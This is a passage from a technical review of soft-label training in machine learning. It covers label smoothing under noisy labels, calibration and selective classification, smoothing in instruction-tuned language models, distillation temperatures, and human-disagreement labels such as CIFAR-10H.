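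−c log p − (1 − c) log(1 − p)

This loss is lowest at p = c, so if 20% of the labels are wrong, the target confidence should be 0.8. By the same calculation, a forecaster who can state only one level of confidence does best by stating their overall accuracy. More classes add a constant to the loss but don't change the best p. For ten classes, p = 0.8 corresponds to a = 0.22.

If the test labels also contain errors, the best confidence is even lower, because a correct prediction can be marked wrong. With ten classes and independent errors in 20% of both the training and test labels, it falls to 0.64.

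These formulas predicted the test loss well for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but they did not predict accuracy. On the digits, the amount of smoothing that gave the best accuracy was far from the amount that gave the lowest loss. When more than about 10% of the labels were wrong, the usual weak smoothing lowered accuracy by up to 8% compared with no smoothing, whereas very strong smoothing was better than either. Chen and colleagues had no explanation for this.

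In *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020) also tested smoothing on noisy labels. They replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones and measured accuracy on clean test images. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 70.86% without smoothing to 71.55% at a = 0.2, then fell to 70.59% at a = 0.6. The best value of a matched the noise rate on ImageNet but was far above it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Forward correction, which builds the noise rate into the loss, reached 73.35% on ImageNet, so smoothing is not the best remedy when the kind of noise is known.

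Still, smoothing reduced the influence of wrong labels. At a = 0.2, the network assigned 53% of the mislabelled training images in CIFAR-100 to their true class, up from 40%, and 8% to the wrong recorded class, down from 18%. Calibration did not improve along with accuracy. ECE was 0.111 without smoothing, 0.108 at a = 0.1 and 0.156 at a = 0.2.

A rival account predicts that noisier labels call for less smoothing. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, point out that noise already flattens the labels. If a network sees many similar images and a fraction e of their labels has flipped to the other of two classes, the average label is what smoothing of strength 2e would produce. Let r* be the best amount of smoothing for clean labels. The amount to add on top of the noise is then

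r = (r* − 2e) / (1 − 2e)

For r* = 0.1, no smoothing is needed at a noise rate of 5%. At 20%, the formula gives r = −0.5, which sharpens the target beyond the hard label, to 1.25 for the recorded class and −0.25 for the other. These values are not probabilities, but the loss is still defined, and the negative weight penalizes the network for predicting the other class. On several small datasets with artificial noise, Wei and colleagues found that the best smoothing rate did go from positive to negative as the noise increased.

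The two theories disagree because they make different assumptions about how networks learn. Chen and colleagues assume that the network memorizes individual labels, so every wrong label produces a confident mistake unless smoothing limits the network's confidence. Wei and colleagues assume that the network learns the average label of similar images, in which case further smoothing only makes it underconfident. Large networks can do either, depending on how long they train, so the noise rate alone doesn't determine whether to smooth or sharpen the labels. Wei and colleagues observe that networks learn the clean examples first, and recommend starting with hard labels and switching to negative smoothing later.

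*Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing* (2020) derives a smoothing strength that varies with the input and is higher where the classes overlap more. Clear cases would get almost no smoothing, but the method requires an estimate of the overlap.

### Accuracy on shifted images

The evidence is mixed on whether label smoothing makes a network more accurate on inputs unlike the training data. In *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods*, Chun, Oh and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers with and without smoothing and tested them on the same kinds of corruption that Ovadia and colleagues used, such as blur and noise.

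On CIFAR-100, label smoothing alone slightly increased error, from 16.5% to 16.7% on clean images, from 45.1% to 46.5% on corrupted ones, and from 72.2% to 74.4% when a black square covered the center. On ImageNet, it reduced error on clean images from 23.7% to 22.3% and mean corruption error, which expresses errors relative to those of an older network, from 77.6 to 74.4. The improvement was 1.5 percentage points for noise and 4.3 for blur.

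They also combined smoothing with other training techniques, such as Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Smoothing lowered the error on corrupted images in five of eight recipes on CIFAR-100 and five of six on ImageNet. Most of the changes were a few points or less, and each comes from a single figure per recipe, so some may be due to chance. Accuracy hardly changes on natural shifts, as Roschewitz and colleagues found. Smoothing could plausibly help a little on some kinds of corruption, but there is no good evidence that it helps in general.

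The largest improvement was against an adversarial attack that changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss. Error under this attack fell from 91.9% to 73.6% on ImageNet. But the attack takes only one step, and Chun and colleagues note that none of these methods is a provable defense.

The same experiments show that softening labels too much can worsen calibration. Smoothing cut the plain CIFAR-100 network's ECE from 0.080 to 0.025, but adding it to mixup, which already softens the labels, raised ECE from 0.079 to 0.152.

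### Recognizing unfamiliar inputs

Some images belong to none of the classes a network was trained on. A common way to detect them is to flag images on which the network has low confidence. This works only if confidence is lower on these images than on images from the training classes, so lowering confidence on both does not necessarily help.

Lee and Cheon (2020), in *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, found that label smoothing made networks worse at detecting unfamiliar images. They trained networks on house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with different amounts of smoothing, then tested them with images from other collections mixed in, including handwritten digits, clothing and indoor scenes. They measured detection as the chance that a network ranks a random familiar image above a random unfamiliar one. Every level of smoothing they tried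 lowered this chance, and more smoothing lowered it further. For SVHN and CIFAR-10, it dropped sharply once smoothing exceeded the amount that gave the best calibration.

Lee and Cheon base their explanation on outlier exposure, a method that improves detection by training the network to give uniform predictions on a set of unfamiliar images. Label smoothing also pushes predictions towards uniform, but on the familiar images, so it reduces the difference in predictions that detection relies on. Spreading probability uniformly seems to cause the problem, not soft labels in general. When they trained a network on familiar images with soft labels from a model that had undergone outlier exposure, the network detected unfamiliar images about as well as that model did.

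Chun and colleagues found the opposite in six of their eight CIFAR-100 recipes, where smoothing lowered the detection error averaged over seven sets of unfamiliar images. But for the plain network, which is the closest match to Lee and Cheon's setup, the error only fell from 18.1% to 17.6%. In the other recipes, smoothing interacted with techniques that themselves affect confidence, lowering the error from 28.7% to 17.9% in one and raising it from 19.8% to 25.6% in another. Lee and Cheon varied only the amount of smoothing, which makes their result more convincing for plain smoothing, though it may not carry over to every way of training.

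### Choosing which answers to withhold

A classifier can also defer to a person when its confidence falls below a threshold, which is called selective classification. The share of inputs it answers is its coverage. Because the threshold can be set anywhere, only the ranking of inputs by confidence matters. Good calibration does not guarantee a good ranking. For example, a forecaster who gives the average chance of rain every day is well calibrated, but the forecasts do not show which days are more likely to be wet.

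Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained two kinds of network on ImageNet and a third to label the pixels of street scenes, varying only the amount of smoothing. Smoothing slightly lowered the error rate when the networks had to answer every time, but it made them worse at ranking their answers by confidence, and more smoothing worsened the rankings further. With error on ImageNet limited to at most 1%, the smoothed networks could classify almost none of the images.

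The damage was greater under input shift. Xia and colleagues combined 40,000 ImageNet photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same classes, and kept each network's predictions only for the 10% of images on which it was most confident.

| Smoothing | Error rate on all answered images | Sketches answered | Error rate on answered sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 1,148 | 6.4% |
| a = 0.1 | 5.2% | 1,666 | 17.8% |
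| a = 0.2 | 8.5% | 2,280 | 24.1% |
| a = 0.3 | 10.0% | 2,362 | 27.4% |

The smoothed networks were more accurate over the whole collection, but they answered more sketches and got a larger share of them wrong. Smoothing lowers average confidence, but here it left the networks too confident on inputs that differed from the training data, relative to their confidence in other answers.

This is surprising because smoothing the true probabilities would preserve their order. It would also preserve the order of a network's predictions if the network fitted every input equally well, but no network does. Xia and colleagues traced the problem to the training gradients. Compared with hard labels, smoothing adds a downward push on the largest logit of

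a × (probability that the prediction is right − 1/K)

With 1,000 classes and a = 0.1, the push is 0.095 for a prediction that is 95% likely to be right and 0.050 for one that is 50% likely. If the network is equally confident in both, smoothing lowers the logit of the one more likely to be right about twice as strongly, which moves it below the other in the ranking. Consistent with this, among predictions with the same softmax probability, the wrong ones tended to have a higher top logit in networks trained with smoothing, but not in those trained on hard labels.

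The top logit therefore contains information about errors that the softmax probability leaves out. Logit normalization, a fix that Cattelan and Silva had proposed for classifiers in general, makes use of it. It replaces the softmax probability with the largest logit divided by a norm of all the logits:

max_k v_k / (Σ_k |v_k|^p)^(1/p)

where v_k are the logits after subtracting their mean and validation data determine the power p. For predictions with similar softmax probabilities, this tends to give a lower score to those with a higher top logit, so the likely errors move down. Normalization recovered most of what the smoothed networks had lost and made little difference to the hard-label ones. It needs no retraining, but one has to know that it is necessary. Xia and colleagues note that smoothing is so common in ImageNet training that some papers don't mention it, and they suggest that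 it may explain why several accurate public models are poor at selective classification.

### Language models after instruction tuning

Language models are also classifiers, with one class for each token in the vocabulary. After training them on large amounts of text, developers usually tune them on instructions paired with good responses. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that this instruction tuning makes models overconfident on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They treat this as a case of input shift because the exam questions differ from the tuning examples.

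Smoothing the labels during tuning removed much of the overconfidence. The table gives MMLU results for three models tuned on the Tulu 3 instruction collection, without smoothing and with smoothing at a = 0.1.

| Model | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, smoothed | ECE, hard labels | ECE, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60.0% | 60.3% | 0.096 | 0.028 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.1% | 64.6% | 0.050 | 0.012 |
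| Gemma 2 2B | 53.3% | 53.1% | 0.341 | 0.020 |

Calibration also improved with the two other tuning sets, though less with Alpaca, where Mistral's ECE fell only from 0.134 to 0.094. As with image classifiers, the models' confidence estimates improved but their accuracy did not. These models are small by current standards, and the results may not apply to much larger ones.

Smoothing helped less in smaller versions of Llama 3, with 3 billion and 1 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a limit on how confident such models can become. A language model computes its logits by multiplying an internal vector of D numbers, where D is the hidden size, by a matrix with one column per token. If the entries of the vector and the scale of the matrix have fixed bounds, the size of the logits can grow only in proportion to √D. A model with a small hidden size therefore cannot put one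 logit very far above the rest. A large vocabulary limits confidence further, because the other tokens together take up more probability. The model's predictions thus have a minimum entropy that rises with vocabulary size and falls with hidden size. If a model can't become overconfident, smoothing would only make it more underconfident.

The argument is sound as a bound, but it may not explain the results. Vocabulary size has only a weak effect on the logit gap from the start of this section. At a = 0.1, the gap is 12.6 for 32,000 tokens and 14.7 for 256,000. The exam questions also have only a few answer options, and a model can be very confident among those while spreading some probability over the rest of its vocabulary. Gemma 2 2B is the hardest case for the theory to explain, because it has a small hidden size and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, yet it was the most overconfident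 of the three models and improved the most. Huang and colleagues offer its soft cap on logits as an explanation, but by their own formula, limiting the logits should make high confidence harder to reach.

Smoothing can also increase the memory needed to train language models. Efficient implementations of the hard-label loss avoid storing the logits of all tokens, but the smoothed loss depends on all of them. For a batch of 8,192 tokens in Gemma 2 2B, a plain implementation needed 28,000 MB of memory to compute the loss and its gradients. Huang and colleagues wrote a version that needs 1,164 MB, about the same as an efficient hard-label loss.

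Another test is whether smoothing helps in languages that are rare or absent in the tuning data. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested models from the same three families on translated exam questions from two benchmarks, one with 29 languages and one with 42. Tuning on data mostly from widely used languages also made the models more confident when answering in other languages, but improved their accuracy little or not at all. In Yoruba, which does not occur in the tuning data, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same.

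Smoothing reduced this overconfidence without any tuning data in the rarer languages. Averaged over the 42 languages, it cut the ECE of Gemma 2 2B after tuning on the OpenHermes collection from 0.317 to 0.044, while accuracy went from 37.2% to 37.0%. The model's ECE before tuning was 0.051, so smoothing mostly prevented the increase that tuning would otherwise have caused. The benefit was smaller for models that were less overconfident. Mistral-7B's ECE fell from 0.053 to 0.043 with the same tuning data. On the 29-language benchmark, which has up to ten answer options per question, Llama 3.1 8B's ECE fell only from 0.159 to 0.153.

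Some failures also don't show up in the averages. When the researchers tuned Mistral-7B on Alpaca and tested it in Amharic, ECE rose from 0.144 without smoothing to 0.204 at a = 0.1 and 0.321 at a = 0.2. Accuracy stayed at about 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options. The entropy of the model's answers fell by about a fifth, so smoothing had made it more confident in a language it could barely use. In English, the same model's accuracy dropped from 54.4% without smoothing to 46.9% at a = 0.2.

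## Softened teachers in knowledge distillation

Unlike smoothed labels, the soft targets in distillation can give the wrong classes different probabilities, and these can vary from image to image. How much the student benefits depends on how much of this information remains after softening.

### How distillation works

The trained teacher's logits for each training image, divided by a temperature T before the softmax, give the soft targets. The student's logits for the same image go through the same division, and training minimizes

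(1 − β) H(y, p) + β T² H(q(T), p(T))

Here y is the hard label, p is the student's ordinary prediction, and q(T) and p(T) are the softened predictions of the teacher and the student. The weight β sets how much the teacher counts, and at β = 1 the hard labels have no effect on the loss. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

Raising the temperature shrinks the gradients of the soft part by about T², and the factor T² compensates for this. Luong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently Informative Soft-Label Temperature for Knowledge Distillation*, go through what happens at high temperatures. If the logits average zero and are small compared with T, exp(z/T) is about 1 + z/T. With the factor T² included, the gradient on a student logit z_k is then about

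(z_k − v_k) / K

where v_k is the teacher's logit and K the number of classes. So at high temperatures the student copies all of the teacher's logits, with equal weight on every class. At low temperatures, improbable classes hardly affect the loss, and the student mostly copies the top answer and its closest rivals.

### Equally soft, but not equally informative

Suppose a teacher model is given a photo of a car and computes logits of 8 for "car", 5 for "truck" and 1 for "carrot". The table compares the resulting targets with smoothed labels.

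| Target | Car | Truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Smoothed label, a = 0.1 | 0.933 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Teacher, T = 1 | 0.952 | 0.047 | 0.001 |
| Teacher, T = 4 | 0.607 | 0.287 | 0.106 |
| Smoothed label, a = 0.59 | 0.607 | 0.196 | 0.196 |

The last two targets assign the same probability to "car", but only the teacher's target indicates that "truck" is nearly right. The label smoothed at a = 0.1 has higher entropy than the teacher's target at T = 1 (0.29 against 0.20), though it contains less information.

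The example also shows why a higher temperature can help. The push on each of the student's logits is proportional to the gap between the student's probability for that class and the target. An untrained student gives each class a probability of 1/3. At T = 1, the downward pushes on "truck" and "carrot" are 0.286 and 0.332, almost the same as with a hard label. At T = 4 they are 0.046 and 0.228, so the resemblance between cars and trucks affects training from the start.

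### Better teachers with worse students

If a teacher learned from smoothed labels, its outputs may contain less of this information. Müller and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. A teacher trained with hard labels and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, misclassified 0.67% of the test digits, and its student misclassified 0.74%. Replacing dropout with label smoothing lowered the teacher's error rate to 0.59% but raised the student's to 0.91%. The student made only 17 more mistakes on the 10,000 test digits, and removing dropout may have contributed to the increase.

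Their second experiment is more informative. They distilled ResNet-56, a fairly deep image network, into the older and shallower AlexNet on CIFAR-10, without using the labels. They produced soft targets either by applying temperatures from 1 to 16 to a teacher trained on hard labels, or by training teachers with different amounts of label smoothing and keeping the temperature at 1. To compare the targets fairly, they converted the softness of each into an equivalent amount of label smoothing, just as T = 4 corresponds to a = 0.59 in the car example.

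Label smoothing made the teachers more accurate, up to a = 0.6. But the smoothed teachers' students did no better than an AlexNet trained on smoothed labels without a teacher, and sometimes did worse. All the students of the hard-label teacher beat that baseline.

Müller and colleagues also estimated how much information the difference between two logits contains about which of 600 training images produced it. The maximum is log 600, or 6.4 nats. The estimate rose early in training and then declined, especially with smoothing. With smoothing, it ended slightly above log 2, or 0.69 nats, the value if the logits identified only which of two classes an image belonged to. This fits the tight clusters that smoothing produces inside a network.

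### The dispute over smoothed teachers

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, found the opposite. They distilled at T = 1, again without labels. On ImageNet, smoothing left the accuracy of a ResNet-50 teacher at about 76.1% but raised the accuracy of ResNet-18 students from 71.4% to 71.8% and of ResNet-50 students from 76.3% to 77.1%. On photographs of 200 bird species, the students improved by 1.3 and 1.4 points, but the smoothed teacher was also 1.6 points more accurate than the unsmoothed one.

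They argue that the lost information, such as how much a poodle resembles a fish, matters little to a classifier. A classifier does need to separate similar classes, such as toy and miniature poodles, and smoothing moved the clusters of such classes further apart. The loss was also far from complete, since the variance of ResNet-50's predictions within a class fell only from 0.322 to 0.311.

Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, trace the conflict to the distillation temperature. They distilled ResNet-50 teachers trained either on hard labels or with label smoothing at a = 0.1. The table gives the students' accuracy in percent.

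| Student | T | ImageNet, hard-label teacher | ImageNet, smoothed teacher | Birds, hard-label teacher | Birds, smoothed teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 80.2 | 80.9 |
| | 2 | 71.3 | 68.4 | 80.8 | 80.4 |
| | 3 | 69.6 | 66.6 | 80.8 | 78.2 |
| | 64 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 73.6 | 67.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 76.5 | 77.0 | 82.9 | 83.7 |
| | 2 | 76.2 | 76.1 | 82.5 | 83.4 |
| | 3 | 75.4 | 75.8 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
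| | 64 | 74.3 | 74.6 | 79.8 | 77.2 |

At T = 1, the smoothed teacher is better in every column pair, though only slightly for ResNet-18 on ImageNet. At T = 3, the ResNet-18 student scores about 3 points lower with the smoothed teacher on both datasets. Chandrasegaran and colleagues argue that a higher temperature raises the probabilities of classes similar to the correct one much more noticeably than those of unrelated classes, which draws the student's representations of similar classes together and undoes the separation that Shen and colleagues described. Distances between class centers supported this for ten ImageNet classes, with one exception on the validation images. Chandrasegaran and colleagues recommend T = 1 for smoothed teachers and note that a higher temperature can't restore information that smoothing has erased.

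Flattening the teacher's outputs too much may also contribute. An ideal teacher trained with a = 0.1 on 1,000 classes gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 at T = 1. This drops to 0.087 at T = 2 and 0.020 at T = 3, because a higher temperature raises the small probabilities of the 999 wrong classes, and these add up. Most of the loss then comes from the wrong classes, which probably hurts a small student most because it has little spare capacity. A teacher trained on hard labels can have larger gaps between its logits, so it stays more confident after they are divided by T.

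Temperature explains the digits experiment well, because Müller and colleagues trained the student in that experiment to match the teacher's logits by squared error, which is equivalent to using a high temperature. But it doesn't explain their CIFAR-10 result, where smoothed teachers didn't help even at T = 1. CIFAR-10 has only ten fairly distinct classes, so smoothing may have had few similar classes to separate. Flattening twice, once in the teacher's labels and again by temperature, is clearly risky for small students, but whether a smoothed teacher helps at T = 1 seems to depend on the task.

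### Softness or information

If distillation worked mainly by making targets softer, label smoothing should work almost as well. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods with different amounts of training data. The teacher trained on the full dataset, and students of the same architecture trained on only a fraction of it. The table gives CIFAR-100 accuracy with hard labels and the change in percentage points from each method.

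| Share of the data | Hard labels | Label smoothing | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | +0.5 | +9.8 |
| 10% | 35.4% | +0.4 | +25.5 |
| 20% | 53.2% | +0.5 | +16.7 |
| 40% | 65.7% | +0.6 | +8.8 |
| 100% | 74.4% | +0.5 | +2.1 |

Distillation and label smoothing looked broadly similar with all the data. With a tenth of it, distillation improved accuracy by 25 points and label smoothing by less than one. Higher temperatures increased distillation's benefit when data were scarce. Replacing the teacher's probabilities with its top answer reduced that benefit, so the probabilities of the other classes matter.

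These students had indirect access to data they never saw, because the teacher had learned from all of it. Distillation can lower accuracy when that access is of little use. Lanzillotta and colleagues also adapted a pretrained teacher to new datasets by retraining only its last layer. With 1,020 flower photographs, distillation raised the student's accuracy from 35.8% to 41.4%. With 75,750 food photographs, it lowered accuracy from 81.8% to 75.1%, because the teacher was only 70.8% accurate.

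Soft targets can also perform worse than hard labels. *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (2026) reports that small neural networks trained on hard labels had an AUC 0.034 higher than those trained with the full distillation setup on five health datasets. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

### What else the soft labels transfer

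Soft labels can even pass on facts that don't follow from any pattern. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained teachers to memorize random labels for random inputs. They then trained students on the teachers' soft labels for some of the inputs and tested them on the rest. In an example with three classes, students trained on 60% of the inputs got about 50% of the others right, compared with about 30% for students trained on hard labels.

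A linear classifier with two classes shows how a student can learn labels its teacher memorized, even for inputs the student never saw. With d input features, the teacher has d weights, and each of its logits gives the student one linear equation for them. Such a teacher can memorize random labels for almost 2d inputs. If it memorizes 1.5d and the student gets the logits for 80% of these, the student has 1.2d equations for d unknowns. The student can then solve for the weights and reproduce the labels of the other 20% exactly.

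Behrens and Zdeborová found the same effect in GPT-2, an early language model, which they trained to assign 6,000 random number sequences to 1,000 random classes. Students trained on soft labels for 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences classified 21%, 52% and 65% of the remaining sequences correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

Both extremes of temperature remove this information, because the soft labels become hard labels at very low temperatures and uniform at very high ones. The factor T² in the loss magnifies small differences, so the information remains usable at higher temperatures than it otherwise would. This may be why students in the ImageNet experiment still reached 65% or more at T = 64.

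Between these extremes, a higher temperature also transfers more of the teacher's failures. Behrens and Zdeborová trained teachers to add numbers modulo 113, and stopped training some after they had memorized their examples but before they had learned the general rule. At T = 10, students of these teachers matched the teachers' poor accuracy on new sums, despite training five times as long. At T = 0.1, where the labels are nearly hard, a student could discover the rule and outperform its teacher. If the teacher had already learned the rule, T = 10 let the student learn it from less data.

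A flatter target can make a student match its teacher more closely, whereas in other cases flattening reduces a signal's influence. The flatter target is useful only if the probabilities the teacher assigns to wrong answers are worth copying.

### A temperature for each example

A fixed temperature flattens some targets far more than others. Luong and colleagues measured the entropy of teacher targets on CIFAR-100, where the maximum is 4.6. Some had an entropy near or below 2.0, while others reached 4.5 and were practically uniform. They propose setting the temperature for each image i from the teacher's largest logit:

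T_i = max_k v_k / ρ

With ρ = 2, the car photo with logits of 8, 5 and 1 gets a temperature of 4, and a photo with logits of 4, 2.5 and 0.5 gets a temperature of 2. Both photos then have the same target probabilities of 0.607, 0.287 and 0.106. A fixed temperature of 4 would have given the second photo a target of 0.475, 0.327 and 0.198. The rule needs logits with a consistent zero point, because adding 10 to every logit changes the temperature but not the teacher's prediction at T = 1.

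The student gets its own temperature in a similar way, so it doesn't have to match the absolute size of the teacher's logits. The method also multiplies each example's loss by both temperatures, which gives more weight to confident predictions.

For one pair of networks on CIFAR-100, ordinary distillation reached 73.3% accuracy. The weighting alone raised this to 74.4%, the individual temperatures alone to 76.5%, and both together to 77.0%. These tests used images like those seen in training, and they don't show that softening sharp targets further is always best. When Luong and colleagues changed only the 5% of targets with the lowest entropy, raising their temperature from 4 to 5 gave 73.8%, but replacing them with hard labels gave 74.2%.

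The rule assigns lower temperatures where the teacher's logits are small. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) includes a similar experiment with whole classes, using a teacher temperature of 0.5 for difficult classes and 5 for easy ones. Liu and Ziebart's robust classifier instead flattens predictions where training data are sparse. Liu and Ziebart wanted to limit the harm from confident mistakes, whereas Luong and colleagues want every target to be equally informative. These aims could conflict on shifted inputs, because small logits may mean that the teacher can't classify the input reliably, and a low temperature would hide this.

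### Students on shifted inputs

*ShiftKD* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether distilled students cope better with input shift. It distilled ResNet-50 into ResNet-18 on five image collections. In three of them, the test images differ in style from the training images, such as cartoons instead of photographs. In the other two, a misleading cue changes, so that hair color no longer goes with gender or a digit's color indicates the wrong class.

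| Dataset | Student without distillation | Distilled student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (styles) | 76.0% | 81.1% | 82.6% |
| OfficeHome (styles) | 63.5% | 65.4% | 70.7% |
| DomainNet (styles) | 34.4% | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| CelebA-Blond (hair color) | 83.9% | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| ColorMNIST (digit color) | 11.0% | 12.9% | 11.9% |
| Average | 53.8% | 56.3% | 57.8% |

Distillation helped on all five datasets, most on PACS. On ColorMNIST, which has two classes, every method's accuracy stayed far below the 50% expected from guessing. The teacher had learned to rely on color, and its soft labels didn't discourage the student from doing the same. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of softer targets, because the distilled students also received the teacher's information.

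More elaborate methods rarely beat ordinary distillation. Logit standardization rescales each image's logits to a common spread, which works much like giving each image its own temperature. It averaged 55.5%, slightly below ordinary distillation, although it does well on images like those it was trained on. A stronger teacher didn't help on PACS either. A student distilled from a larger network that scored 83.3% reached only 78.8%.

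Changing the inputs used for distillation may help more. *Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher* (2023) reports that distillation with mixup gave better accuracy and calibration on corrupted CIFAR-100 images than plain distillation. The student outperformed its teacher on images corrupted with snow and frost.

*Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) describes a distillation method for language models that gives less weight to examples where the teacher's predictions change between variants of the same input. Its "temperature" controls how much the weights differ and does not soften the labels. For models trained to find answers in Wikipedia passages, the strongest weighting beat a nearly even one by 7.6 points on news articles and 9.8 on real search questions, measured by F1, a score for overlap with the correct answer.

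Students also inherit much of their teacher's calibration, including its errors. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that students trained on the teacher's full distribution are calibrated, while those trained only on its top choice are not. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026) distilled four teachers into one small network on CIFAR-100, with mixup. Raising the temperature from 2 to 10 lowered the student's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.050 to 0.037 when the teacher was overconfident, but raised it from 0.036 to 0.067 when the teacher was underconfident. Accuracy fell by 0.6 and 1.3 points, respectively.

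### One teacher, different students

A learner shift occurs when the same teacher trains a new student. Zhang and colleagues distilled one transformer, DeiT-Small, into four students and tested them on PACS. With ordinary distillation, the students' accuracy ranged from 63.7% to 75.6%. Standardizing the logits made little difference to two of them but lowered ConvNeXt-Tiny from 68.7% to 35.6% and ViT-Tiny from 63.7% to 37.9%. Results for these two varied widely between runs, so unstable training may explain the drops.

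The experiments by Chandrasegaran and colleagues give a cleaner comparison, though without input shift. On ImageNet, raising the temperature from 1 to 3 with the smoothed teacher lowered accuracy by 5.0 points for the ResNet-18 student and 1.2 for the ResNet-50 student. With the hard-label teacher, the drops were 2.0 and 1.1 points. The teacher's training made almost no difference to the larger student's drop, but the smaller student lost far more accuracy when label smoothing and the higher temperature both flattened the teacher's outputs.

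However, small students don't always need sharper targets. On the bird photographs with the hard-label teacher, ResNet-18 and the even smaller MobileNetV2 did best at T = 2, while ResNet-50 did best at T = 1. The differences were less than a point, but they suggest choosing the temperature separately for each student, which is easy if one stores the teacher's logits instead of its softened probabilities.

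## Human disagreement as training labels

Soft labels can also come from people. If 36 of 51 people call a blurry photo a cat and 15 call it a dog, its label can be 0.71 "cat" and 0.29 "dog". The split indicates how hard the photo is and which mistake is reasonable. Label smoothing, by contrast, adds the same amount of uncertainty to every image, and soft labels from a teacher network carry over the network's mistakes along with its uncertainty.

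### Fifty-one judgments per image

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected such labels for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and called the resulting dataset CIFAR-10H. They recruited 2,571 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and each person sorted 200 images into the ten classes. After excluding 14 people who failed attention checks, they had 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image.

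They trained eight kinds of image network on 9,000 of these images at a time, using either the original hard labels or the human proportions. The test set closest to the training data was the 50,000 images normally used for training. They also tested on CIFAR-10.1, which has 2,000 newer images from the same source, and on 210,000 ImageNet photos of the same classes from CINIC-10. The most distant test set, ImageNet-Far, also includes related animals, with gazelles labeled as deer and zebras as horses.

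The table gives averages over the eight networks for the nearest and the most distant set.

| Test set | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, human labels | Cross-entropy, hard labels | Cross-entropy, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Training on human labels improved results for every network on every test set, and the gain was larger on test sets further from the training data. The accuracy gain was small, and it grew in percentage points but not as a share of the errors. Human labels removed about 6% of the errors on CIFAR-10 and 4% on ImageNet-Far. They reduced cross-entropy much more, by 29% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on ImageNet-Far.

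Lower confidence alone could explain most of the large drop in cross-entropy on ImageNet-Far. Giving all ten classes equal probability scores log 10, or 2.30, so the hard-label networks did worse than a forecast with no information, even though their top answer was right half the time. A network with the same 49.4% accuracy that always gave its top answer a probability of 0.494 and split the rest evenly would score 1.80, about as well as the networks trained on human labels. However, choosing 0.494 requires knowing the accuracy on the shifted images, while training on human labels achieved a similar score without using any of those images.

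On held-out CIFAR-10 images, the networks trained on human labels were also far less confident than the others when they were wrong, as they should be, and only slightly less confident when they were right. In experiments by Xia and colleagues, label smoothing did nearly the opposite, reducing confidence most on the answers most likely to be right.

### Human information or just softness

Peterson and colleagues tested whether any soft label would work by first training the networks on the 50,000 ordinary images and then continuing on 9,000 images with different kinds of label. They tried mixup, and they tried averaging the human proportions within each class, which gave every cat photo the same soft label. They also tried sampling, in which each image gets a hard label drawn at random from its human proportions, with a new draw in every epoch (one pass through the training data).

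The table shows cross-entropy averaged over the eight networks.

| Labels | Held-out images, human proportions | Held-out images, correct labels | CIFAR-10.1, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hard labels | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Mixup | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| One human soft label per class | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Human soft label per image | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Hard labels sampled from human proportions | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.37 |

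Peterson and colleagues conclude that human labels beat the alternatives. The first column clearly supports this, although a network trained on human proportions has an obvious advantage when the test is to predict them. The evidence from CIFAR-10.1 is weaker. The ten class averages achieved about 85% of the improvement from individual soft labels, and mixup beat individual soft labels for two of the eight networks. Most of the benefit there seems to come from information about roughly how much doubt is appropriate and which classes people confuse. Human labels also did slightly worse than hard ones on held-out images when scored against the correct labels, as less confident training signals usually do when the test data resemble the training data.

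These controls cover only the mildest shift. On CINIC-10 and ImageNet-Far, Peterson and colleagues compared human labels only with hard labels, so their experiments don't show whether class averages or mixup would have produced the same growing gain.

The adversarial tests are similarly ambiguous. Under a one-step attack, human labels raised average accuracy from 21% to about 25%, though accuracy improved for only five networks, fell for two and did not change for one. They also cut cross-entropy from about 5.7 to 2.8, which is still worse than giving every class equal probability. A stronger attack that takes many small steps reduced accuracy to 0% with ordinary labels and 1% with human ones. Loss under this attack rose more slowly for the networks trained on human labels, but this reflects lower confidence in wrong answers more than robustness.

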